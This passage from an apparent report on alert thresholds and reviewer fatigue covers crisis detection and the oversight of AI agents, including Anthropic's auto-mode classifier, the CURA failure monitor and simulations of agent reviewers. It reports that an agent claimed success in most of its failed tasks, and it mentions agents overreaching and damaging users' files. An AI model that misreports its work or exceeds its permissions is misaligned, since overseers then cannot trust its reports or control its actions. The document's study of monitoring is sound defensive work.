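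AI companies already use models to monitor their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week. After further filtering and summarising by AI, staff at Anthropic, which built the agents, read about 50 of these records, or one in 2,000. A shift supervisor would have far fewer agents to watch, but would depend just as heavily on the software to choose the right cases.

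## Combining the two methods and setting the threshold

Keyword triggers and semantic flagging tend to fail on different messages. A word list can't catch the pupil who is giving away his guitar, while a model may give a low score to new slang that staff could add to the list the same day. Using both makes sense, but the benefit depends on how the designer combines them and sets the threshold.

| | Keyword trigger | Semantic flagging |
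|---|---|---|
| Misses | Any danger phrased in words that aren't on the list | Fewer hints missed, but private codes and unfamiliar cases can score low |
| False alarms | Many, from jokes, idioms and homework | Usually fewer, depending on the threshold |
| Cost of each check | Almost nothing | Low for a small classifier, high for a language model with a policy |
| Delay | Too short to notice | Short for a classifier, longer for a model that reasons first |
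| Traceability | Staff can see the phrase that matched | A score, or an explanation that may not match the verdict |
| Upkeep | Add new phrases and remove bad ones | Relabel, retrain or edit the policy, then check calibration again |

### Three ways to combine them

The cheapest combination puts the keywords first. Software compares every message with the list and sends only the matches to a model. This is a cascade, a series of checks in which each stage passes only some cases to a slower or costlier one. Its error rates come from multiplying those of the stages:

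share of real cases flagged = s₁ × s₂

share of harmless cases flagged = f₁ × f₂

Here s₁ and f₁ are the shares of real and harmless cases that match the list, and s₂ and f₂ are the shares of those real and harmless matches that the model then flags. If each stage flags 90% of the real cases that reach it and 10% of the harmless ones, the cascade flags 81% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones. Compared with a single stage, the cascade cuts false alarms to a tenth but nearly doubles misses, from 10% to 19%.

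A list in this position should be much broader than one that sends alerts directly. If "feel terrible" matches a harmless message, the only result is one extra check by the model, but a message that the list misses never reaches the model.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the condition under which a cheap first stage saves money. If the first stage costs c₁ per message, the next stage costs c₂, and the first stage settles a share a of the messages by itself, then it saves money when a > c₁/c₂. A word list costs so little that it nearly always meets this condition, but the saving shrinks as staff add phrases, because more messages then go on to the model. And if a small classifier is cheap enough to run on every message, the designer has little reason to filter its input with a word list.

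Alternatively, the software can raise a flag whenever either method does. Then it misses only the conversations that both methods miss, but it raises nearly all the false alarms of both. Suppose a list misses half of the real cases and a model misses one in ten. Together they would miss one in twenty if their mistakes were unrelated, but still one in ten if the list found only cases that the model also found.

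The audit of the mental health chatbot Ash by Stamatis and colleagues suggests a simple version of this design. In 77 of the 80 relevant conversations that Ash's safety classifier missed, the chatbot had given the user the 988 crisis number, so software that also searched the chatbot's replies for that number would have flagged them. The other three concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. The audit doesn't show how often the chatbot gave the number in harmless conversations, so the search could produce many false alarms.

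A designer can also leave nearly everything to the model but keep a short list of phrases that always trigger escalation, whatever the score. A school might include "I'm going to kill myself" on that list. Staff can then test the rule and promise parents that it holds, but they also have to review every joke that contains the phrase, because the model can't filter them out.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar rule. In its auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, and companies can add other actions to this category. Anyone who wants such an action has to run it themselves or leave auto mode. The classifier still has to recognise the action, so this rule gives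 a weaker guarantee than a plain text match.

### A filter and a simple model at a telehealth company

The best-documented cascade of keywords and a model was used by Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, to find crisis messages among those that patients sent to their care teams. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and its results for October 2022.

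The filter contained 275 words and phrases, including "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". It reduced words to their basic form, so that "ran" and "runs" both matched "run". Messages that matched went to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that used the words and short phrases in each message to estimate the probability that it was a crisis. The software posted the likely crises to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where crisis specialists read them.

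| Stage | Messages in the month | Messages a day | Share that were crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages from patients | 102,471 | 3,306 | 0.5% |
| Past the keyword filter | 9,795 | 316 | 5.7% |
| Flagged by the model | About 820 | 26 | 66% |

The message counts in the last row are calculated from the paper's sensitivity and precision. The filter alone would have sent the specialists 316 messages a day, about 18 of them real crises. The model cut the 316 messages to 26 and missed about 3% of the crises that reached it.

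Before the system was introduced, the average response time was over nine hours. With it, the median time for a message to reach a specialist's attention was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of the remaining delay came from the software checking for new messages only every ten minutes. Medians are less affected by very slow cases than averages are, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

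Swaminathan and colleagues give the model's specificity as 0.97, but this applies only to messages that had already matched the filter. Across all harmless messages, the system raised roughly 280 false alarms in 102,000, a specificity of about 99.7%. Someone who applied the 0.97 to every message would expect about 3,000 false alarms in the month, about eleven times the actual number.

In an earlier test on 481 messages, a third of them crises, the specificity was just 0.12, meaning the model flagged nearly nine out of ten harmless messages. To collect enough crises, the researchers had used messages that patients sent in the week before a recorded emergency, so many of the harmless messages also came from people in serious trouble. They argue that these were much harder to distinguish from crises than an ordinary thank-you note.

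This explanation is plausible, but the paper's numbers aren't fully consistent. The paper reports a threshold of 0.01 and a median score of 0.019 for harmless messages in the October test. At that threshold, the model would have flagged more than half of the harmless messages it read, not 3%. The threshold in use was presumably higher.

The paper also gives two different counts of the crises the filter missed. A table lists 28 among the messages that didn't match, while the text describes four, which used phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". The filter's reported sensitivity of 99.3% matches the count of four. With 28, it would be about 95%. Both counts include only crises that reached the specialists by another route, usually because support staff noticed them. The researchers presumed that every other unflagged message was harmless.

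A team of specialists who can open the patient's medical record can manage twenty-six messages a day, but that would be far too many for a parent or a form teacher. The specialists also counted ambiguous messages such as "I'm so depressed" as correct flags, and a parent alerted to each of these might well disagree. For lay overseers, the cascade would need another stage to do the checking that the specialists did.

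Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade that checks the AI's own actions, with a language model at both stages. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
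| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but there were only 52 dangerous ones, so the figures for misses are rough. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history. More reasoning reduced false alarms here, but it also gave the model more chances to dismiss a correct alarm.

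When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The software stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and needs no human attention. This approach could spare a shift supervisor most of the alerts from an AI agent, but nothing similar is available when the conversation is with a suicidal teenager.

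### Precision at low base rates

Cerebral's first stage was right about one time in eighteen, even though it let through only 9% of harmless messages. The reason is the low base rate. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the specificity p. The software correctly flags a share s × b of all conversations and wrongly flags a share (1 − p) × (1 − b), so:

precision = s b / [s b + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

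With the two pairs of test results for Verily's crisis filter (0.990 and 0.992 on simulated messages, 0.982 and 0.859 on the second dataset), the formula gives:

| Base rate | Precision with the simulated-message figures | Precision with the second dataset's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.7% |

Nelson and colleagues also calculated the 72% precision figure, and they put the precision of OpenAI's moderation model at about 90% for the same base rate. A buyer who looked only at precision would therefore choose OpenAI's model, which missed more than half of the simulated crises.

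The calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation needs attention by s / (1 − p). For Verily's filter, this multiplier is about 124 with the first pair of figures and 7 with the second. Cerebral's filter multiplied the odds by about 11 and its model by about 32. The odds started at 1 to 181, rose to about 1 to 16 after the filter, and reached about 2 to 1 after the model, which is the 66% in the table. Each stage of a cascade multiplies the odds again, so two mediocre checks can together produce a usable alert.

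People who run computer networks have long had this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits the researcher Axelsson with setting it out formally about two decades ago, and describes it as a main cause of alert fatigue even now.

The base rate depends on the product and on what the designer counts. Crises made up 0.5% of Cerebral's messages. In the random sample of conversations with Ash, 1% mentioned suicide or self-harm, while OpenAI estimated the rate for ChatGPT messages at 0.05%. At 0.05%, even Verily's better pair of figures would give a precision of only 6%. A school shouldn't expect a detector to be as precise there as it was in a clinic.

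### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Low precision can still be acceptable if a miss is bad enough. Suppose a calibrated model gives a conversation a probability q of needing attention. If the software flags it, there is a chance of 1 − q that this is a false alarm. If it doesn't, there is a chance q of a miss. Flagging has the lower expected cost when:

(1 − q) × cost of a false alarm ≤ q × cost of a miss

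Rearranging this gives the threshold:

q ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

To weigh misses against false alarms, the team at Cerebral asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss. They settled on twenty. The threshold for a calibrated model is then 1/(1 + 20), or 0.048, so the software should flag a message with a 5% chance of being a crisis. The paper's threshold of 0.01 came from searching the data for the lowest combined total of misses and false alarms, with each miss counted as twenty false alarms. It would match 0.048 only if the model's scores were accurate. It would have been interesting to ask patients the same question.

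Here, the harm of a miss means the harm an alert would have prevented. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) explains this with ovarian cancer. It puts the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if the cancer is missed and 15% if doctors find it, so finding it lowers the chance by 80 percentage points. Needless surgery carries a 5% risk of serious complications. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

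In their data, a threshold of 31% produced the fewest errors overall, but it missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 2% at the 6% threshold. Minimising the number of errors gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless operation, and a developer may make that choice without noticing.

Wynants and colleagues conclude that no threshold suits every setting, because the harm from each kind of error depends on what happens next. The same is true of escalation. Suppose a school considers a missed crisis 50 times as bad as a needless talk with the counsellor. It should alert the counsellor when the probability of a crisis reaches 1/51, about 2%. If it considers a needless visit from the police ten times as bad as the needless talk, it shouldn't call them until the probability reaches 10/60, about 17%. The school can use one model for both decisions if each has its own threshold.

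The formula can also help staff choose the short list of phrases that are always escalated. At Cerebral's ratio of twenty to one, a phrase belongs on the list if at least one in 21 of its matches is real, which staff can check by counting. "Kill myself" might qualify in a school where pupils seldom joke that way but not in one where such jokes are common.

Nobody can measure exactly how harmful a missed crisis or a false alarm is, especially when a child's life is at stake. Every threshold still implies a ratio between the two harms, even when the people who set it refuse to name one. A school that sets its threshold at 0.5 treats them as equally bad, whether or not anyone meant to.

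### When there isn't enough time

The cost formula treats each conversation separately, regardless of how many others are waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the missing condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. When the volume is too high, reviewers often take less care over each item. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

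Securly, which sells monitoring software to schools, counted nearly 1.2 million interactions between pupils and AI tools in more than 1,300 American districts from December 2025 to February 2026. As Klein reported in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (2026), Securly flagged about 2% of them, over 24,000 in all, for violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. For web searches, the share was 0.4%.

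This is a vendor's count of its own flags, so the true base rate could be much lower than 2%. Securly's chief executive said the company had years of practice with searches, while its work on AI interactions was brand new, which might account for some of the difference. The volume was also still small, averaging fewer than 20 red flags per district in twelve weeks.

A school that uses the AI tutor in daily lessons might have 1,000 interactions a day. At Securly's rate, the software would flag 20 of them. GoGuardian, a competitor of Securly, says its specialists take under three and a half minutes on average to receive, review and act on an urgent alert (GoGuardian, 2026). A school counsellor might need five minutes, because they have to find the conversation and read the context. Reviewing all 20 flags would then take 100 minutes a day, but the counsellor has only 30 minutes.

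Suppose the model is calibrated and its scores over a five-day week look like this (the numbers are invented, apart from Securly's rate):

| Score | Interactions a week | Of these, need attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | 10 | 5 |
| 0.10 to 0.29 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.048 to 0.09 | 70 | 4 |
| Below 0.048 | 4,900 | 1 |

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the school should flag every conversation that scores 0.048 or higher. That produces 100 flags a week and finds 13 of the 14 real cases. But the counsellor can review only 30 flags in 150 minutes. If the school raises the threshold to 0.10 to reduce the flags to 30, it finds 9 of the 14 cases.

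The formula would give a threshold of 0.10 if a miss were only nine times as bad as a false alarm. The school is using that threshold because it has run out of counsellor time, not because its view of children's safety has changed. But the effect is to give a crisis less than half the weight the staff gave it, and the principal should at least know that. Reviewing the other 70 flags would take just under six hours a week and find four more pupils in need, or about an hour and a half per pupil. Given that figure, the school might find the money.

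A second stage could do better than a higher threshold. Suppose a language model or an outside reviewer reads the 100 flags, removes four out of five false alarms, and wrongly dismisses one real case in twenty. The counsellor would get about 30 alerts, 12 of them real. She or he could review them in the same 150 minutes and would find three more pupils than with a higher threshold.

The second stage has to pass on the real cases, though. Gaggle advertises that its human reviewers send schools alerts for less than 3% of what its AI flags. At that rate, the imaginary school would get no more than three alerts a week, so at least ten of the 13 real cases would never reach the counsellor. Gaggle's AI may flag far more trivial material than the software in this example, in which case 3% could be about right. But a low number of alerts doesn't show that the reviewers dismissed the right flags.

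Working exactly to the limit is also risky, because flags don't arrive evenly. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a person who checks AI drafts while other tasks wait. As the queue grows, each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a draft must be more likely to contain an error to justify a review. In a school, this is a reason to keep some of the counsellor's time free and let urgent cases jump the queue. Reviewers may also tire as alerts increase, so past some point more flags would lead to more dangerous cases being missed, as in the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026).

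*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) examines a similar shortage in hospitals. If an intensive care unit has only three free beds, a model that selects patients for admission does less good than its accuracy suggests. Hospitals can recover some of the benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, although mistakes then have worse consequences. A school could copy this by paying its crisis service to take the highest-scoring cases whenever the counsellor is full.

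When time is short, what the reviewer can still change also matters. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks AI answers by severity, review time and whether a correction is possible, as well as by the chance that they are wrong. Its test used a benchmark instead of human reviewers, but the reasoning applies to supervisors. A supervisor with time for only one case should look at a 30% chance that an agent is about to delete customer records rather than a 90% chance that it has already told a customer the wrong opening hours.

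Some methods save time by sending people only the uncertain cases. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), software decides cases that score above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and people review the rest. When reviewing time is fixed, the best cases to review are those with scores nearest 0.5. That result assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that false positives and false negatives are equally bad. In the school's table, following this rule would take reviewers' attention away from scores between 0.05 and 0.10, where four pupils a week need help.

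### Alarms with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Designers who can't agree on costs may prefer to start from the number of false alarms people will tolerate. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built such an alarm for AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They tested it on 361 desktop tasks, of which the agent completed 290 and failed 71. The agent declared success in 64 of its 71 failures, so people couldn't rely on its own reports to find them.

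At each step, the monitor combines six signals into a risk score S. One of them is a set of keyword patterns for phrases such as "going in circles" in the agent's written reasoning. Others include how much the agent writes and whether the screen changes in unexpected ways. The monitor keeps a running total W:

W now = max(0, W before + S − 0.5)

One odd step adds little to the total and soon fades, but a long run of them raises the total to the threshold and sets off the alarm.

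The researchers needed only successful runs to set the threshold, and they set some aside for this. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it in steps, counting how many of these runs set off the alarm at each step. They stopped when the count was too high to rule out a false-alarm rate above the limit, and kept the threshold from the step before. This gives 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, if future runs resemble those in the sample.

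| Limit on false alarms | False alarms on successful runs | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

The limit applies to a whole run, so false alarms don't accumulate over a long task as they do when a designer knows only the error rate per message. The method also needs no examples of failure to set the threshold, which would suit a school that has few recorded crises. But the school would need people to confirm that its sample of conversations was harmless, and its limit would have to be much stricter than 10%, which would allow 500 false alarms a week across 5,000 interactions. To guarantee a 1% limit by the same test, the school would need about 300 harmless interactions without a false alarm. A 0.1% limit would require about 3,000.

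The guarantee covers only false alarms. With the false-alarm limit set at 10%, the monitor missed more than half of the failures, including all of those in the document and media player tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and with few signs of trouble. The false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, so a company would have to set the threshold again after each such upgrade.

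A monitor that never raises an alert still meets a guaranteed limit on false alarms. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tested warnings for several kinds of AI agent with a 10% limit, the monitor raised no alerts in 25 of 48 experimental runs. Anyone offered such a guarantee should therefore ask for the detection rate at the same threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) shows that a designer can instead guarantee a maximum miss rate, though with more false alarms. A limit on misses seems closer to what a parent would want, but setting that threshold requires examples of real failures, which most schools lack.

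Some monitors keep adjusting the threshold to hold the rate of alerts steady. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this can hide a problem that develops slowly. If distress among pupils rises a little each week before exams, the software raises its threshold to match, the number of alerts stays the same, and nobody notices. A counsellor who always reads the 30 highest-scoring conversations could miss the rise too, so the school should also track how many conversations pass a fixed score each week.

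## Alert fatigue: how it arises, how to measure it, what reduces it

A school counsellor might dismiss a real alert for several reasons. Most of her last thirty alerts may have been false, or she may have been reading alerts for two hours. Real cases may be so rare that she no longer expects one. She may also trust the software to have dealt with anything serious. People call all of these alert fatigue, but they need different remedies. For example, a shorter shift won't help if she has learned, correctly, that most alerts are false.

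Most of the evidence comes from places with far more alerts than any family will see. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), an American primer on patient safety, cites a hospital whose intensive care monitors gave 187 warnings per patient per day.

### Learning that alerts are usually false

A hospital in Singapore used an alert that asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. It appeared every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, analysed 66,049 of these alerts. The doctors dismissed 91.2% of them, usually in under three seconds. The average time they spent on an alert fell from 5.9 seconds at the first to 2.4 seconds at the 60th, and senior doctors were about as quick as interns.

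The researchers gave each doctor a habit score H, which started at 0 and changed after every alert:

new H = H + α (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.65, and responding to the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert. But a high score could reflect either a thoughtless habit or a reasonable opinion that the alert is useless, and a doctor seeing a message for the 60th time doesn't need six seconds to read it.

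Repetition seems to matter more than how busy clinicians are. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time, although the paper cites another study in which responses to an alert about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% in 36 weeks.

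False alarms don't always make people miss more real cases. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers at an American university sorted 50 simulated computer security alarms. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group took about 40% longer, but the typical participant in each group caught about 85% of the real attacks.

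The second group's median precision was much lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.80 for the first. Most of that gap arose because a larger share of the second group's alarms were false. People who catch 83% of real attacks and wrongly pass on 21% of false alarms would have a precision of 0.80 on the first set of alarms and about 0.39 on the second, without any change in their judgement. The session also lasted less than an hour, and nobody told the volunteers which alarms had been false, so they had little chance to learn to ignore alarms.

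A parent who gets three alerts a year won't develop a habit like the doctors', but she will usually find out whether each alert was real, and three false alarms may be enough to make her distrust the next one. The security paper also summarises experiments in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of its alarms. Some parents may therefore ignore about two-thirds of a company's alerts if it truthfully tells them that this share is false.

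### Tiring over a session

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Researchers have since found similar declines in many laboratory tasks. The best study of real work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found something different when it followed 360 experts in England as they read mammograms from more than a million women.

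The experts' ability to find cancers didn't measurably change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also got faster, going from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Almost all of the women they stopped calling back didn't have cancer. A Norwegian study, however, found that cancers detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, along with a 19% drop in false alarms. In both countries, readers seem to have become more reluctant to raise an alarm, with a larger drop in detection in Norway.

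Radar operators have to catch a signal before it disappears, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen and the reader can choose when to rest. A counsellor who reviews 30 flagged conversations at her own pace is closer to the mammogram reader, though she has less training and may have pupils waiting to see her. A parent who gets one alert doesn't review for long enough to tire. She may be exhausted at midnight, but getting fewer alerts that day wouldn't have made her less tired.

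### Missing rare cases because they are rare

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 test mammograms into the normal work of a Boston hospital over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

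The radiologists knew that the later session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But laboratory searches show the same pattern. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

The closest parallel to reading conversations is an email task. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails to process, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock point out that the more attacks security software blocks by itself, the rarer the remaining ones become, and the worse people get at spotting them.

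Filtering out harmless conversations has the opposite effect, because it makes real cases more common among those that people read. About a third of the alerts that reached staff in Lawrence, Kansas, were real, so rarity was probably a smaller problem for them than the number of alerts and the hours at which they came. Rarity matters more for reviewers of raw flags, and for supervisors who approve hundreds of harmless requests from an AI agent before a dangerous one arrives.

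### Trusting a system that is usually right

People can accept a single wrong verdict because a machine produced it, but trust can also build up over months of good results. There is less evidence for this gradual build-up than for the other causes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people use AI, said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they had confidence in the system. Checking less can be a sensible use of time, but some participants hadn't noticed at the time that they were paying less attention.

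*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed faults that gave no visible sign, because they ran general checks instead of tests that would have exposed them. Neither study shows whether people check less after a longer run of correct work. Testing that would require giving different people runs of different lengths.

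This cause may affect parents most, because they usually receive nothing from the system. A father who set up alerts a year ago and has received none may conclude that his son is fine, but the software may have missed something, or the link between their accounts may have stopped working.

### A simulation of a reviewer who gets worse

If attention runs out, sending a person more cases can make a system less safe. Emre Turan simulated this in June 2026, in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, with a reviewer who approves or rejects actions by a coding agent. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further case, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

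r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of cases the reviewer has handled. If the reviewer's capacity is 25, the 50th case is 25 over capacity, so r = 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and the reviewer has an even chance of missing a dangerous action. From the 65th case on, the reviewer catches one in five dangerous actions.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that software had scored for risk. Actions that scored below a threshold ran without review, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer.

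| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating about 80 of the 125 actions worked better than escalating them all. The software let some dangerous actions run, but the reviewer was less tired when reviewing the others.

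No human took part in the simulation. It assumes that every case past a limit makes a reviewer worse, so, as Turan acknowledges, it had to show that too many cases eventually do harm. Turan also chose difficult actions and labelled about two-thirds of them as dangerous, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real company. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even overnight.

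Turan proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers. Such a study could randomly assign people to review 10, 50 or 150 actions, place the same known dangerous actions at random points, and record how many the reviewers catch at each point. Giving half of them breaks would show how quickly attention returns. Results from the mammogram readers suggest that the capacity is above 200 for some people and tasks.

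### Approving an agent's requests

Developers of coding agents already have some of these data, because an agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

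A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since nearly all of the requests may be harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits Turan's idea of a reviewer who gets worse, but the testers were unreliable even early on, when about five in six approved the dangerous command. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been faster and less careful than the rest. Anthropic also used the study to argue for replacing most of these requests with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

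People did better in a smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve the agent's actions one by one let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Each participant saw seven such actions, so overreach was much more common than in Anthropic's test, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

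Some people stop looking at requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

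*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company therefore shouldn't treat a supervisor's fiftieth approval as evidence that they would be happy for the software to stop asking for approval.

### Signs that attention is failing

An organisation can track five signs, each of which may have an innocent explanation.

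| Sign | What to record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to open | Minutes from delivery until someone opens the alert | It arrived at night or during a lesson |
| Time spent | Seconds spent with the alert and conversation open | The reader knows the case or has become quicker with practice |
| Share dismissed | Alerts closed without action, by category | The alerts are false |
| Agreement with planted cases | Share of known test cases judged correctly | The test cases are unusually hard |
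| Decline over a shift | The four measures above for early and late cases | Staff deal with the clearest cases first |

Combinations of measures are more informative than single figures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when an agent's work becomes more complex. A steady fall in how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent is another warning sign.

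The share of alerts dismissed is easy to misread, because a dismissal can be correct. Wang, Goh and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014 and that 5.5 million of those dismissals were wrong, which would make about nine in ten correct.

Someone can open an alert without acting on it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts to primary care doctors and found that the doctors went straight to the patient's record after opening 33.8% of them. They did so about half the time when the alert recommended a test or a change of medication, and 28% of the time when it only gave information. A school could record both whether the counsellor opened the conversation and whether they then contacted the pupil.

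Planted cases test attention most directly, because someone already knows the right answer. Airports, for example, project fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn at once that the image was a test, and those who fall below the required standard have to retrain. But a few planted cases can't measure one person's detection rate precisely. If a counsellor catches eight out of ten, her true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. The school would have to combine results across staff or collect them over many months.

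A company can send a mother an alert clearly marked as a test, but not a fake one saying her child may be suicidal. The marked test shows whether the message arrives and how soon she opens it, though not how well she would judge a real alert. A school that sends fake alerts to staff should get their agreement beforehand and make sure nobody calls a family about an invented crisis.

Measuring the decline in reviewers' performance over a shift requires that the order of cases be unrelated to their difficulty. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could check this because their mammogram data came from a trial in which two experts read the same cases in opposite orders for some batches. A school could have two reviewers do this with non-urgent flags, but urgent flags have to go first.

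### What reduces it

**Cutting low-value alerts** is the remedy with the strongest evidence. In a randomised trial, nine Dutch intensive care units each switched, at a randomly chosen time, to drug-interaction alerts for high-risk combinations only. Among the 9,887 patients, the switch reduced the number of high-risk combinations given by 12% (plausible range 5% to 18%). The trial therefore measured an effect on patients, not just how often doctors dismissed alerts. But only five of the units had used drug-interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts in the other four.

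Repeated alerts are a good first thing to cut, given what Ancker and colleagues found. If a pupil writes ten worrying messages in an evening, the counsellor needs one alert that updates with each message. A new message should still interrupt her if it suggests the danger has become more serious.

PSNet recommends grading alerts into tiers by severity and letting only the most serious interrupt people. This is sensible, but the evidence is thin. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, only single-site studies have so far shown that tiers are feasible. The same is true of software that learns which alerts each clinician dismisses and stops sending them. In a school, such software would be dangerous because it would learn to hide whatever alerts an exhausted counsellor had been ignoring.

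*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* cites studies in which reading mammograms in one uninterrupted batch reduced the number of women called back without affecting the number of cancers found. A counsellor could therefore read the lower-tier flags together at a fixed time each day, but a message about something that may happen tonight can't wait for that.

**Rotation.** European airport rules limit how long screeners can watch baggage images before a break, usually to 20 or 30 minutes. But at one airport, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many fake threats as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues likewise favour letting experts decide when to rest. A rota for night alerts is still worth having so that the same teacher doesn't lose sleep every night, though no trial shows that it would help her spot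 more real cases.

**Feedback and practice.** In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that did contain a T, and showed the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

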